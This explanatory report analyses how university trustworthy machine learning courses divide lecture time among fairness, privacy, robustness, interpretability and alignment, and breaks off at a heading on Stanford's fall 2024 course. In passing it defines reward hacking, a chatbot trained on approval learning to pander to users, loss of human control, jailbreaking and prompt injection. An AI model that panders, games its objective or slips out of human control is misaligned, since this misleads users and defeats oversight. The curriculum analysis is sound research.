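# How trustworthy machine learning courses divide their lecture time, and which subjects they leave out

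## What these courses cover and how their lecture time is counted

Trustworthy machine learning is the study of whether people can rely on models that learn from data. A model that is accurate on a test set may still leak the records it learned from, fail when someone slightly alters its input, or make more mistakes about one group of people than another. Many universities teach these problems together in one course, usually for students who already know some machine learning. In several of these courses, the instructor lectures for part of the term and students present research papers for the rest.

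Instructors differ on which properties belong in a trustworthy machine learning course. Stanford (2022) named four: explanations, fairness, privacy and robustness. The four topics in the University of Pennsylvania's *CIS 4270/5270* (2026) are robustness, uncertainty, interpretability and AI alignment. Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute's *CSCI 6962/4180 Trustworthy Machine Learning, Fall 2025* (2025) covers the alignment of language models, attack models, privacy, robustness and fairness. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) leaves out fairness and privacy, though it describes both as core parts of the subject.

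Lecture time shows how a course chooses among subjects more precisely than a list of topics does, because each term has a limited number of class meetings. Counting it can test the claim that courses gave alignment and catastrophic risk at most one lecture before 2023. It can also test the claim that courses have since added material on large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, at the expense of fairness. Testing either claim requires fixed definitions of the subjects and fixed rules for counting.

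### The subjects

Fairness concerns whether a model's errors and decisions disadvantage some groups or individuals. The University of British Columbia's course *EECE 571J* (2022) opens with the case of Amazon scrapping a recruiting tool that showed bias against women. Robustness concerns whether a model keeps working when inputs are deliberately altered, training data is corrupted or conditions change. The same course page gives an example in which hidden commands manipulated the voice assistants Alexa and Siri.

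Privacy concerns whether a model or its training reveals information about the people in the data. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* gives the example of someone obtaining patients' medical records by reconstructing training samples from a language model. Interpretability, which many courses call explainability, covers methods for explaining a model's outputs or inner workings. Overview slides from Stanford show a credit classifier that uses income, missed payments, length of credit history and a few other figures. A rejected applicant would want to know which of these figures counted against the application.

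Research on uncertainty aims to make a model's confidence match how often it is right. If a model assigns 90% confidence to its reading of each of a hundred X-rays, about ninety of those readings should be correct. Some courses teach this as part of robustness, and others give it a separate unit.

Alignment is the problem of making AI systems pursue what their developers and users intend. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), a research agenda from a meeting of more than 100 participants, describes how training a chatbot to say things users approve of can teach it to pander to their opinions.

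### What syllabi call alignment and safety

On many syllabi "alignment" means preference training, a set of techniques for adjusting a language model using human or AI judgments of its answers. In the best-known version, reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of answers, a second model learns to predict which answer they would prefer, and the language model is then trained to produce answers that the second model scores highly. Direct preference optimization skips the second model and trains the language model directly on the comparisons. Penn lists "AI alignment" among its topics, and two classes on its schedule fit that label. One covers reinforcement learning from human feedback and the other covers "Direct Policy Optimization", which is evidently direct preference optimization. Both follow a background class on reinforcement learning.

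The wider problem is how to give a system the right goal and how to tell whether it has learned that goal. *Reward Learning* (Van Roy, 2025), a set of Stanford lecture notes, introduces the problem with King Midas, who wished that everything he touched would turn to gold and lost his food and his daughter as a result. He stated his preferences inaccurately, and the genie optimised for what he had stated. A Cornell lecture, *Reasoning & Reward Hacking* (2025), lists seven overlapping names that researchers use for such failures, including specification gaming and goal misgeneralisation. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two of the mechanisms. In goal misspecification, the stated objective is a poor proxy for the intended one. In goal misgeneralisation, the system learns a goal that fits its training data but wrongly applies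 it in new situations. Preference training is an attempt to solve the wider problem, but the pandering chatbot shows that it can also create a new instance of it, because approval is itself a proxy. A course can teach preference training thoroughly without raising this difficulty.

Catastrophic risk is the possibility that advanced AI causes very large-scale harm, through misuse or loss of human control. A class on it might discuss how AI could help with biological weapons, or how people could lose control of AI. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines a loss of control scenario as one in which AI systems come to operate outside anyone's control, with no clear path to regaining it. A lecture on preference training doesn't have to cover biological weapons or loss of control.

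Jha, Svarc and Bagiński (2026), in *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities*, divide the meanings of "alignment" in a similar way. They use "task reliability" to mean that a system does what people want, and they include the fine-tuning of chatbots in it. "Social judiciousness" concerns a system's effects on society, including harm from biased training data. "Takeover avoidance" concerns future systems that optimise for outcomes people do not want. These categories only loosely match the meanings above. For example, they group malicious use with social effects, whereas catastrophic risk includes large-scale misuse. They mainly argue that progress under one meaning can be a setback under another. Making a language model invent fewer facts improves its reliability, but a researcher who fears takeover may object that it also makes the model more competent without a matching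 safeguard.

If that argument is right, an hour on preference training is no substitute for an hour on loss of control, and counting both as "alignment" would hide the difference. Jha and colleagues trace the phrase "AI alignment" to work on takeover around 2016, which academic and industry researchers later adopted for other purposes. More course pages could therefore use the word even if courses still spent no lecture time on catastrophic risk.

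"Safety" is no more precise. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* applies it to any system unlikely to cause harm, whether through misuse or malfunction. Penn uses it for ensuring that a recommended decision "is always safe", which is mostly a matter of robustness, and gives autonomous systems and healthcare as examples. RPI counts measuring biased, toxic and privacy-sensitive content as part of alignment, so some of its alignment teaching may also cover fairness or privacy. The subject of a class has to be judged from its full title and readings. If these contain only the word "alignment", the class should be recorded as alignment of an unspecified kind.

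### Counting rules

Lecture time is counted in content sessions, which are scheduled classes on one of the course's trust subjects. The count includes classes in which students present published papers on a trust subject, such as privacy. It excludes logistics, machine learning reviews, exams and student project presentations. It also excludes general overviews of trustworthiness, because they belong to no single subject. The total is the number of dated entries rather than the last lecture number, because lecture numbering can skip or repeat. Penn's goes from Lecture 2 to Lecture 5 and uses 27 and 28 twice.

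Geng, Shah and colleagues (2026) turned course schedules into data in *Mapping the Emerging Curriculum for AI-Assisted Software Engineering via Syllabus Analysis*, extracting 211 topic entries from the public materials of 23 American courses. Three of the researchers labelled 93 of the entries over three rounds, comparing their labels and refining the definitions after each round. They stopped when their agreement reached 0.80 on Fleiss' kappa, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance, and then divided the remaining 118 entries among themselves. When they coded how courses assess students, they left ambiguous features unlabelled instead of guessing. Trust subjects should be labelled with the same caution, so a class listed only as "guest lecture" should get no subject.

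When a class covers more than one subject, its time is split equally among them unless the schedule gives a different division. UBC's *EECE 571J* (2025) has a session on "LLMs: Alignment and Jailbreaking Attacks", which counts as half alignment and half robustness. Jailbreaking is the use of prompts that get a model past its safeguards. The same course has a class on "Fairness, Ethics, Society", a third of which counts as fairness. In a course of 18 content sessions, that third is 1.9% of the total, whereas counting the whole class as fairness would give 5.6%. Both figures are defensible, which is a reason to print the rule next to the result.

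Sessions also vary in length, both between courses and within them. Penn's classes last 90 minutes and RPI's just under two hours. Simon Fraser University's course meets for two hours on Tuesdays and one on Thursdays, so a subject taught only on Tuesdays gets twice the time of one taught in the same number of Thursday sessions. Hours are therefore a better measure than session counts, but many schedules list only dates.

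A language-model session is a content session whose title or required readings are mainly about large language models. It also counts toward its trust subject. Penn's class on "Jailbreaking LLMs", for example, counts as both a robustness session and a language-model session, and its class on "Uncertainty Quantification for LLMs" counts as both an uncertainty session and a language-model session. Because of this overlap, the share of language-model sessions should not be added to the shares for trust subjects. Sessions are counted both ways so that a class that switches its examples from image classifiers to chatbots still counts toward its old subject, and a session on bias in language models still counts toward fairness.

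### Cut, diluted and absorbed

A subject's share of a course's sessions can fall because the subject is diluted, cut or absorbed. It is diluted when the instructor adds sessions on other subjects. For example, if one of a course's 18 content sessions is on fairness, fairness has 1/18 of the sessions, or 5.6%. Adding three sessions on other subjects lowers that share to 1/21, or 4.8%, though students hear just as much about fairness as before. A subject is cut when its session is removed, and absorbed when it remains only as part of another session.

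| What happens to the course | Fairness sessions | Content sessions | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 1 | 18 | 5.6% |
| Diluted: three sessions added on other subjects | 1 | 21 | 4.8% |
| Absorbed: fairness gets half of a shared session | 0.5 | 18 | 2.8% |
| Cut: another subject takes the session | 0 | 18 | 0% |

Dilution alone can lower fairness's share of a course only to a limited extent. To halve the share of a single fairness session by adding other material, an instructor would need 36 content sessions, more than most terms have room for. A large fall therefore suggests that fairness was cut or absorbed into other sessions. Because terms have a fixed length, new material usually has to replace something, which could be fairness, an older class on robustness or a week of machine learning review. A course can replace four image-classifier classes with four language-model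 classes without changing fairness's share. Showing that language models pushed fairness out therefore requires evidence that fairness lost sessions, not just that the number of language-model classes grew.

These totals are so small that a single decision has a large effect. In an 18-session course, one guest lecture changes a subject's share by more than five percentage points, so readers can easily read too much into a percentage given without its count and denominator.

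### A worked example from Simon Fraser University

*Trustworthy Deep Learning* is a seminar at Simon Fraser University, in Canada. Its spring 2025 schedule gives the length of every class, which makes the hours unusually easy to count. It lists 25 meetings between 7 January and 8 April, totalling 38 hours. Eleven of those hours were spent outside the trust subjects, on introductions to deep learning, a refresher on language models, general overviews, the release of the course project and a closing discussion. The remaining 27 hours, in 18 sessions, are counted as content hours.

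Robustness takes up 9 of the hours, with 3 each for attacks, defences and certification. Certification means proving that no input change below a given size can alter a model's answer. Classes under the heading "Deep Learning Privacy" take up another 9. Alignment tuning has 3 hours and, judging by the word "tuning", probably covers preference training, but the schedule lists no readings that would confirm this. The remaining 6 hours cover attacks on language models, with 3 hours on prompt injection, which hides instructions in the material a model reads, and 3 on fine-tuning attacks, which retrain a model to weaken its safeguards. No class title mentions fairness or interpretability.

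Those 6 hours could be counted under robustness or security. Prompt injection is a deliberately altered input and a fine-tuning attack corrupts training data, so both fit the definition of robustness. But both are also computer security topics, and RPI keeps a separate area for attacks. Three of the hours under privacy are also hard to classify. Two are about model stealing, in which an attacker copies a company's model by querying it, and one is about watermarking, which marks content or a model to show where it came from. Neither necessarily involves information about a person, and moving these three hours out of privacy changes the result again.

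| How the hours are coded | Robustness | Privacy | Security | Alignment tuning | Fairness | Interpretability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks on language models as robustness | 15 of 27 (55.6%) | 9 of 27 (33.3%) | no such category | 3 of 27 (11.1%) | 0 | 0 |
| Attacks on language models as security | 9 of 27 (33.3%) | 9 of 27 (33.3%) | 6 of 27 (22.2%) | 3 of 27 (11.1%) | 0 | 0 |
| Watermarking and model stealing also as security | 9 of 27 (33.3%) | 6 of 27 (22.2%) | 9 of 27 (33.3%) | 3 of 27 (11.1%) | 0 | 0 |

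The same timetable can therefore be counted as more than half robustness, or as equal amounts of robustness and security with less privacy than either. Privacy would fall further, to 4 of 27 hours (14.8%), if the 2 hours on machine unlearning were not counted towards it. Unlearning can mean removing a person's data from a trained model, but it can also mean suppressing a model's knowledge of biological hazards, as in *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*. Model stealing could also be counted as privacy, because the area RPI calls "Privacy and Confidentiality" includes whether a model reveals "sensitive decision rules".

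The shares also depend on the denominator. Alignment tuning takes up 11.1% of the 27 content hours but 7.9% of all 38 hours. Counting sessions instead of hours does not change the shares in the table, because each category has as many Tuesday classes as Thursday ones, but it does matter for single topics. Differential privacy, which adds noise so that results reveal little about any one person, has one 2-hour session. Membership inference, an attack that works out whether a particular record was in the training data, has one 1-hour session. The separate label for language models applies to 9 of the 27 content hours, or 33.3%.

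The zero counts for fairness and interpretability are more reliable than the percentages, because no regrouping of the titles produces a class on either subject. An hour-long overview of language-model trustworthiness on 13 March may have touched on either one. Even if all of that hour had gone to fairness, the subject would have taken up 1 of 28 content hours, or 3.6%.

SFU also lists "important topics" that the course omitted for lack of time: data poisoning attacks and defences, language-model hallucination, and the social and economic impact of generative AI. Data poisoning would have added to the material on robustness. Fairness, interpretability and catastrophic risk are not on the list, but it ends in an ellipsis, so their absence is weak evidence of what the instructor thought of them. The page also recommends an online course on machine learning safety as optional reading, and some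 of SFU's content comes from that course. Optional reading isn't counted because it uses no class time.

### What a schedule cannot show

Schedules show what a course planned to teach, and SFU marks the topics on its own as tentative. In summer 2026, SFU (2026) cancelled the second class of the term and carried one of the introductory lectures over into an extra meeting. That edition's page is also much harder to code, because from the end of June it lists eleven classes only as "Presentation" and a twelfth as a presentation with closing remarks. These twelve classes make up 18 of the 37 hours that remained after the cancellation. The only content classes with a stated subject are 8 hours of robustness, so a careless count would make robustness 100% of the course, even though the course description also lists differential privacy, unlearning and prompt injection.

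RPI's lecture time is also hard to count by subject. According to the syllabus, the instructor gives one introductory lecture on each of the five areas, and every student leads at least one seminar. The introductory lectures are split equally, but the seminars could mostly cover one area, and RPI keeps the papers and presentations on a class forum. RPI also warns that its archived PDF syllabus is more authoritative than the course website, so the count can depend on which version a researcher uses.

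Lecture titles reveal little about what an instructor taught in class. Penn's course description includes the question of how to ensure that a system decides "in a fair and ethical manner", yet no class on the schedule has fairness in the title. The subject may have come up in the lectures on explanation, in homework, or only in the description. RISE Programme's *Surveys of Enacted Curriculum* describes a method for comparing the content of school curriculum standards, assessments and teachers' actual instruction, which was developed because these often don't match. The public schedules of trustworthy machine learning courses come with no comparable record of instruction. Studies of large syllabus collections, such as *More Than “If Time Allows”* (Garrett, Beard and Fiesler, 2020) on ethics in AI teaching, also depend on what instructors chose to write down.

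Some courses don't publish a schedule, so their lecture time can't be counted. The KTH Royal Institute of Technology in Stockholm has a new course from autumn 2026 on fairness, interpretability, robustness and privacy, but its schedule is not published (*Course syllabus DD2570*, 2026). Geng and colleagues found similar gaps in software engineering, where only 12 of their 23 courses had public learning objectives and one course website had since gone offline. Instructors who post detailed schedules may well teach differently from those who don't, and the size of that difference can't be measured from public pages.

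## Course schedules from before 2023

Ten dated schedules from nine university courses, taught between spring 2019 and fall 2022, list 168.5 content sessions. Only one of these sessions was about alignment or catastrophic risk. It was the last topic in the University of Delaware's *Human-Centered AI* (2021), titled "Artificial general intelligence, superintelligence, and corrigibility". A corrigible AI system lets people correct it or switch it off. The other eight courses had no session on alignment or catastrophic risk.

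### The sample

The schedules come from web searches for courses on trustworthy, secure or responsible machine learning, including searches for courses that taught alignment or safety. The sample of nine misses even some courses that are easy to find. TrustworthyML, a website that lists resources for people new to the field, names four introductory courses, at Toronto, Berkeley, Carnegie Mellon and UC San Diego, and the sample includes only Berkeley's. It also omits some early editions that could be compared directly with later ones, including those at UBC and in Hong Kong and the spring 2021 edition of CS 329T, which Stanford University's *Schedule & syllabus* covers.

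Four of the nine courses approach the subject from computer security. *CS 763* (Hsu, 2019) at the University of Wisconsin covered security and privacy in data science. *Security and Privacy of Machine Learning* (Fioretto, 2021) at Syracuse and *CS 7790* (Oprea, 2021) at Northeastern covered similar ground. *CS 498* (Li, 2020) at Illinois presented trustworthy machine learning mainly as the study of attacks and defences, and Li repeated the course a year later (Li, 2021).

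The University of Illinois also offered ECE 598, an engineering course on dependable AI. The remaining four courses are UC Berkeley's CS 294-131, whose 2019 theme was trustworthy deep learning; Stanford University's CS 335; the Delaware course; and Golnoosh Farnadi's fall 2022 course, *Trustworthy Machine Learning*, which has the same title as the textbook.

| Course and term | Content sessions | Robustness | Privacy | Fairness | Interpretability | Other | Alignment or catastrophic risk |
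|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UC Berkeley, CS 294-131, spring 2019 | 10.5 | 2 | 0.5 | 0 | 2 | 6 | 0 |
| Hsu, Wisconsin, fall 2019 | 28 | 7 | 8 | 6 | 0.5 | 6.5 | 0 |
| Li, Illinois CS 498, spring 2020 | 15 | 12 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Stanford University, CS 335, spring 2020 | 15 | 2 | 1 | 6.5 | 5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Li, Illinois CS 498, spring 2021 | 15 | 10 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Fioretto, Syracuse, spring 2021 | 24 | 8 | 16 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
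| University of Delaware, spring 2021 (rounded) | 10 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 1 | 2 | 4.8 | 1 |
| University of Illinois, ECE 598, fall 2021 | 23 | 12.5 | 0.5 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 0 |
| Oprea, Northeastern, fall 2021 | 17 | 11 | 4.5 | 1.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Farnadi, *Trustworthy Machine Learning*, fall 2022 | 11 | 1 | 3 | 5 | 2 | 0 | 0 |

The robustness column includes attacks on models, testing, verification and the reliability of whole systems. The privacy column includes model stealing, because Northeastern teaches it under privacy, and federated learning, in which many devices train a shared model without pooling their data. The "Other" column includes uncertainty, which has two classes at Berkeley and one in ECE 598. The table leaves out guest lectures and discussions with no stated subject. It omits the opening lectures of CS 498 on supervised, unsupervised and reinforcement learning, although some of these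 also dealt with adversarial settings. Berkeley's half session is the security half of its first class, "course overview/security".

Classifying or counting the classes differently would change some rows considerably, but not the column for alignment and catastrophic risk. Under Wisconsin's own headings, differential privacy has four classes after the course welcome, while adversarial machine learning, applied cryptography, fairness, and programming languages and verification have six each. Coding each class by its title and readings instead moves several cryptography classes into privacy, which then becomes the largest subject. At Syracuse, two dates list two entries each, so the course may have had 22 content meetings instead of 24. Class lengths also differ, from 75 minutes at Wisconsin to 100 at Northeastern.

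### Attacks in some courses, fairness in others

Courses with a background in computer security spent most of their time on attacks and privacy. In the 2020 edition of CS 498, 12 of 15 content sessions (80%) covered robustness and the other 3 covered privacy. At Syracuse, 16 of 24 sessions (66.7%) covered privacy, mostly differential privacy, including its use in training models and in releasing data that changes over time. Neither schedule has a class on fairness, but two of the six student projects Fioretto suggested at Syracuse were about how security or privacy methods affect fairness.

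When fairness appeared in a security course, it usually came late. Oprea began with how attackers alter inputs, then covered poisoned training data and privacy attacks, and reached fairness in the last two classes before the project presentations. The second of those classes was also about privacy, pairing a paper on the privacy risks of fair algorithms with one on how differential privacy reduces accuracy unequally across groups. The course objectives present fairness as a problem that might worsen the risks of adversarial attacks. Fairness took up 1.5 of 17 sessions (8.8%).

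Wisconsin is the exception among the security courses, with six of its 28 classes (21.4%) on fairness. Hsu described differential privacy, adversarial machine learning and applied cryptography as the core of the course, and fairness and formal verification as that year's two advanced topics. This wording suggests that the advanced topics could change from year to year, so a count of one edition may overstate how established fairness was in the course.

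Stanford's CS 335 and Farnadi's course gave fairness similar shares of their sessions but were organised very differently. CS 335 opened with two classes on fairness and later returned to it for language, computer vision and causal reasoning, for a total of 6.5 of 15 sessions (43.3%). A lecture cancelled in late May had five assigned papers on fairness, four of them about fair representations, which encode data in ways that limit the influence of attributes such as gender. If it had gone ahead, fairness would have had 7.5 of 16 sessions (46.9%). Farnadi spent four full weeks on fairness before starting on privacy, and one week on robustness. Fairness took up 5 of the 11 content sessions (45.5%).

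Farnadi's course and Li's have nearly identical titles, yet fairness took up almost half of one and either none or one fifteenth of the other. The name "trustworthy machine learning" is therefore a poor guide to which subject a course put first. The teacher's specialism is a plausible explanation for the difference. Specialisms are unusually easy to see in Berkeley's schedule, which names one or two speakers for each of its eleven content meetings, such as Nicolas Papernot on security and privacy, and Been Kim on explainability. The course description mentions fairness, but none of the class titles do, perhaps because no invited speaker took it as their main topic.

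Courses called "responsible" also favoured fairness. *Teaching Responsible Data Science* (Stoyanovich and Lewis, 2019) describes a New York University course first taught in spring 2019. After a one-week introduction, the course spent two weeks on collecting and cleaning data, three on fairness and diversity, two on transparency and interpretability, two on privacy, and two on law and professional ethics. Fairness had 3 of the 11 weeks after the introduction (27.3%), more than any other module. This share understates the course's attention to fairness, because the introduction used cases of price discrimination and biased job advertising, and the first lab reproduced part of ProPublica's "Machine Bias" investigation. No module covered robustness or alignment.

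Several of the New York students asked for more on transparency and explainable models. Stoyanovich and Lewis don't report any requests for alignment, but they include only some of the comments. The course had no machine learning prerequisite and aimed to reach data science students early in their programme. That may help explain why it spent two weeks on data quality, which had no class of its own in the security courses.

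*Reproducibility as a Mechanism for Teaching Fairness, Accountability, Confidentiality, and Transparency* (Lucic, Bleeker and colleagues, 2021) describes a compulsory master's course at the University of Amsterdam with one general lecture each on fairness, accountability, confidentiality, transparency and reproducibility. Students also discussed three influential papers, one each on fairness, transparency and confidentiality. Excluding guest lectures, two of the eight taught sessions with a known subject (25%) were on fairness.

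However, lecture time is a poor guide to what Amsterdam's students did. The month-long, full-time course centred on a group project in which students re-implemented a published algorithm and checked its results. Depending on the paper it chose, a group could spend most of the month on a single topic, such as fairness or explanations. Lucic and colleagues say that the master's students had asked for a course on responsible AI. About 150 students took the course each year, so its equally divided lectures reached far more people than a typical seminar does.

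Some courses gave the most attention to explainability rather than to fairness or security. A Dortmund seminar in winter 2020/21, also called *Trustworthy Machine Learning*, included eight papers on explainability. Joydeep Ghosh's undated outline for a course on responsible AI gives explainability seven classes, fairness six and "assurance" five.

Four of the first seven content classes in JGU's *Trustworthy AI*, which began in October 2022, were on fairness, two were on interpretability and one was on privacy. The course is not in the table because its last four classes, in January and February 2023, are marked "TBD".

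No class title in the ten schedules mentions language models. The closest match at Northeastern was a class on model extraction and memorisation, where one of the two papers was about extracting training data from large language models. The schedules therefore provide a low baseline for measuring how much language-model teaching grew after 2022. The baseline for fairness varies much more between courses, and some had no fairness sessions that language models could have displaced.

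### Courses that came close to alignment

The Delaware course spent one of its ten content sessions, on 27 April 2021, on general AI, superintelligence and corrigibility. It gave the same amount of time to bias and fairness, and twice as much to interpretability. The course description also lists "singularity", which usually means a point at which machine intelligence accelerates beyond human control. No class title contains the word, but the topic probably belonged in the 27 April session.

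Counting the whole session as alignment or catastrophic risk may overstate the time spent on them, because artificial general intelligence is a level of ability, and a class on it could deal mainly with when such systems might arrive. If only corrigibility counts, the subject had a third of a session, or 3.3% of the course. But students had to read a paper of their choice on each topic and could choose a theoretical or technical topic for a presentation or project, so some may have spent more time on superintelligence than the schedule shows. The page links to slides for the class, which suggests that it took place.

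A course at Johns Hopkins came nearly as close. Liu (2022), in *Advanced Machine Learning*, published both the planned schedule for spring 2022 and the one the class followed. The plan gave two classes to safety in sequential decision-making, where a system takes one action after another, and put "AI safety" in a later week with additional topics. In the actual schedule, both safety topics shared one week with privacy. The course met twice a week, so if the topics in a week split the time equally, AI safety fell from one class in the plan to two thirds of a class.

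Robustness had expanded earlier in the term. Liu had planned two classes on it and one on distribution shift, where a model is used on data unlike its training data. The actual schedule lists adversarial robustness, distribution shift, and two entries on distributional robustness. Fairness kept its two entries, but a planned topic on AI for social good does not appear. The schedule gives no reason for these changes, but subjects near the end of a term are easy to shorten when earlier material overruns. It also lists no readings for "AI safety", so the two thirds of a class on that subject may or may not have dealt with alignment.

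The Stanford course had no class on alignment, but its reading list included *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a 2016 paper on how AI systems can cause accidents, including by exploiting flaws in their objectives. It was one of five papers listed for a class on fair representations and auditing. The full schedule lists 80 papers, counting a repeated one twice. If the paper took up a fifth of its class, alignment would account for 0.2 of the 15 sessions, or 1.3%. Even that estimate is generous, because the class title does not mention safety.

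The absence of alignment from Berkeley's schedule is more surprising, and unfamiliarity with the subject can't explain it. TrustworthyML lists Jacob Steinhardt as one of the course's three teachers and as an author of *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*. Steinhardt led the opening class, on the course overview and security, and none of the later titles refers to alignment. The invited speakers covered other areas, and the course description doesn't list alignment among its topics.

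Alignment was already a topic in a different type of course. Stanford University's *CS 521* (2018), a seminar on AI safety with a different speaker each week, listed "reward misalignment and hacking" among its topics, along with fairness, verification, security and the car industry. Its description doesn't include the number of talks on each topic. The claim about combined courses doesn't cover this seminar, which was dedicated to safety and took place before 2019. But the seminar is evidence that some students could study alignment elsewhere in a university whose trustworthy machine learning course had no lecture on it.

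### What "safety" meant

Most of the safety teaching in these courses was about machines that could crash, fail or come under attack. The clearest example is ECE 598 at the University of Illinois. According to its course description, a trustworthy system must be dependable, meaning safe, resilient, robust and secure, and must provide the reasoning behind its decisions. The description's examples include autonomous vehicles and medical devices. This is the older engineering meaning of safety, in which the main danger is a fault or an attack that causes injury.

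Six of the 23 content sessions in fall 2021 had a title or main paper about self-driving vehicles. They included a General Motors guest lecture on helping vehicles "make safer choices for themselves", a class on testing vehicle software by injecting faults, and one on malware that targets vehicle safety. An opening class on "Reliability, Security and Safety in Real-world Systems" used two readings, on resilient autonomous systems and dependable computing. The University of Illinois had used the same two readings for a similar introduction in fall 2020. None of these titles or readings concerns whether a system has learned the right goal.

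A class on fault injection covers whether a self-driving car stays safe when a sensor or a piece of software fails. This is different from an alignment problem, which a self-driving car can also have, for example if its designer rewards it only for arriving quickly. Counting every class with "safety" in its title as alignment would have given ECE 598 at least one alignment session it did not have.

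Other courses used the word in similar ways. An early edition of a course at ETH Zurich promised "safe, trustworthy, and reliable AI" and taught attacks, defences, mathematical certification and the interpretation of neural networks. The later version described in ETH Zurich (2022) had three parts, on robustness, privacy and fairness, and still none on alignment. Carnegie Mellon University's *24-784 Trustworthy AI Autonomy* (2021) listed "Safe AI" as one of five advanced topics, after eight fundamental ones such as adversarial machine learning and rare-event learning, but the label doesn't show what students learned about safety there. Delaware had one class on "Security, safety, and privacy" and another on superintelligence, so its teacher evidently treated them as separate subjects.

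### How strong the conclusion is

Judging by their schedules, combined courses probably did not commonly spend several lectures on alignment before 2023. Adding Johns Hopkins, New York University and Amsterdam brings the sample to twelve courses, and none is known to have given alignment and catastrophic risk more than one class. The evidence for Amsterdam is the least certain of the three, because its guest lectures varied and Lucic and colleagues describe only some of them.

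Twelve courses are too few to rule out that a sizeable minority gave these subjects more than one class. If 22% of all such courses had done so, a random sample of twelve would still include none of them about 5% of the time (0.78¹² ≈ 0.05). At the usual 95% confidence level, a random sample of this size could therefore show only that the share was no more than about 22%.

The sample isn't random, so even that figure is only a guide. Ten of the twelve courses were in the United States, and all twelve have public records of how they divided their time. Courses in other countries, or with schedules behind a university login, may have differed. The search for counterexamples favored courses that covered alignment. It added Delaware because that course listed corrigibility and singularity, so Delaware's single session shouldn't be used to estimate alignment's average share. Without Delaware,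 alignment took up 0 of 158.5 sessions.

Evidence from the end of the period is also thinner. Five of the ten schedules in the table are from 2021 and only Farnadi's is from 2022, though there is another case from Johns Hopkins that spring. If some courses began to add alignment during 2022, this sample could easily have missed them. "One lecture or none" fairly describes the courses found, and "none" was much more common, but the sample is weak evidence that no combined course did more.

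## How Stanford's course changed between 2021 and 2025

### Why follow one course

Comparing an early course with a later one elsewhere is a poor way to detect displacement, because even courses with nearly identical titles, such as Farnadi's and Li's, gave very different amounts of time to fairness. A 2025 course with one class on fairness would be a steep fall from Farnadi's 2022 course but a rise from Li's 2020 course, which had none, even if no instructor had changed their course.

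Two courses can differ just as much in the same term. RPI and Stanford both taught a course called "Trustworthy Machine Learning" in fall 2025. RPI's covered alignment, fairness, robustness and privacy. The subtitle in Stanford's *Homework 1* (2025) is "Building and Evaluating Agentic Systems". Agentic systems, or agents, use language models to plan and carry out tasks in several steps, with tools such as web search.

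Comparing successive editions of one course avoids many of these differences. The university and the length of the term stay the same, and often the instructor does too, so a researcher can see which sessions disappeared and what replaced them. A few other courses, such as UBC's, allow the same comparison. However, other things also change between editions, including the instructors' jobs and how they grade, and a single course can't show how common a change was.

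Stanford's CS 329T suits this comparison because it ran both before and after ChatGPT's release in November 2022. Stanford described the spring 2021 edition as the first, building on a course that Anupam Datta had created at Carnegie Mellon. It ran again in spring 2022 and in the fall of 2023, 2024 and 2025, and Datta was still teaching it in 2025. Full schedules are available for 2021, 2023 and 2024.

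### Spring 2021 and spring 2022

Stanford's *Schedule & syllabus* for spring 2021 gives two weeks each to explanations, fairness, privacy and robustness. Each of these weeks had a recorded lecture, an 80-minute live class on Tuesday and a lab on Thursday. The labs lasted an hour, according to the slides from the first lab, Stanford's *CS 329T* (2021), and most of them dealt with the homework for that subject. Each subject therefore had 4 of the 16 live sessions in these eight weeks (25%). The shares are the same if the labs are left out or the recorded lectures are added.

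The first fairness week was about definitions, law and measurement. Its recorded lecture covered ways to reduce bias in training data, and individual fairness, the principle that a model should treat similar people similarly. One assigned paper, *Fairness through Awareness*, states this principle mathematically. The difference between a model's decisions for two people must not exceed the difference between the people, on a measure suited to the task.

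The live class that week covered how fair a model needs to be and the legal concept of disparate impact. A rule has disparate impact when it looks neutral but disadvantages one group, as a minimum height for a job disadvantages women. The class also discussed the problems of measuring fairness in the real world, with the critical review *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* as a reading.

The second week was mostly about bias in particular kinds of model. The recorded lecture began with adversarial learning, which trains a second model to predict, for example, a person's gender from the first model's output. Training penalises the first model when the prediction is right, so its output comes to contain less information about gender. The lecture then covered word embeddings, the lists of numbers that language-processing systems use to represent words. One reading, "Man is to Computer Programmer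 as Woman is to Homemaker?", took its title from a biased analogy found in word embeddings. Tuesday's live class covered ethical implications and bias outside language, including in facial recognition.

So the instructors already had fairness material about language, which they could have updated for a course on language models. Although the blocks were equal, explanations got slightly more time because they also came up under privacy and robustness. Students read about how explanations can leak private data, and about attacks that fool LIME and SHAP, two popular explanation methods. The schedule lists no fairness topics outside the fairness block. This is also another pre-2023 course with no class on alignment or catastrophic risk.

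Stanford's description of the spring 2022 course listed the same four subjects, though no dated schedule for that term has turned up. The main change Stanford announced was more time for the term project, because students had enjoyed it the year before.

### Fall 2023

The instructors rebuilt the next edition, the first after ChatGPT's release, around language models. Stanford's new course description began with the attention these models had received since then. The course now had three parts: tools for building applications; the use of language models in education, security and healthcare; and methods of evaluation.

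Stanford's *Schedule & syllabus* for fall 2023 lists fairness once, in a lecture on 12 October about the "space of evaluations". It lists five other items for that lecture: groundedness, consistency, confidence and uncertainty, adversarial attacks, and privacy. If the six items shared the 80 minutes equally, fairness had about 13 minutes. One sixth of the session is a generous estimate, because the class also reviewed the application areas and discussed project ideas, which may have left less time for fairness. The lecture could also be counted as a general overview, in which case fairness would have no time at all.

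Several other subjects had their own sessions, including groundedness on 24 October. Groundedness matters most for systems that search a collection of documents for relevant passages and give them to the language model with the user's question. An answer is grounded if the passages support it. For example, if a hospital chatbot gives a dose that is missing from the guidelines it retrieved, the answer is ungrounded even if the dose is right.

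Two days later, guest lecturer Eric Mitchell taught a class on confidence, calibration and uncertainty. Explainability had one full class and shared another with privacy. Education and healthcare each had a class with guest speakers, and a later lecture covered agents together with models that handle images as well as text.

### Fall 2024

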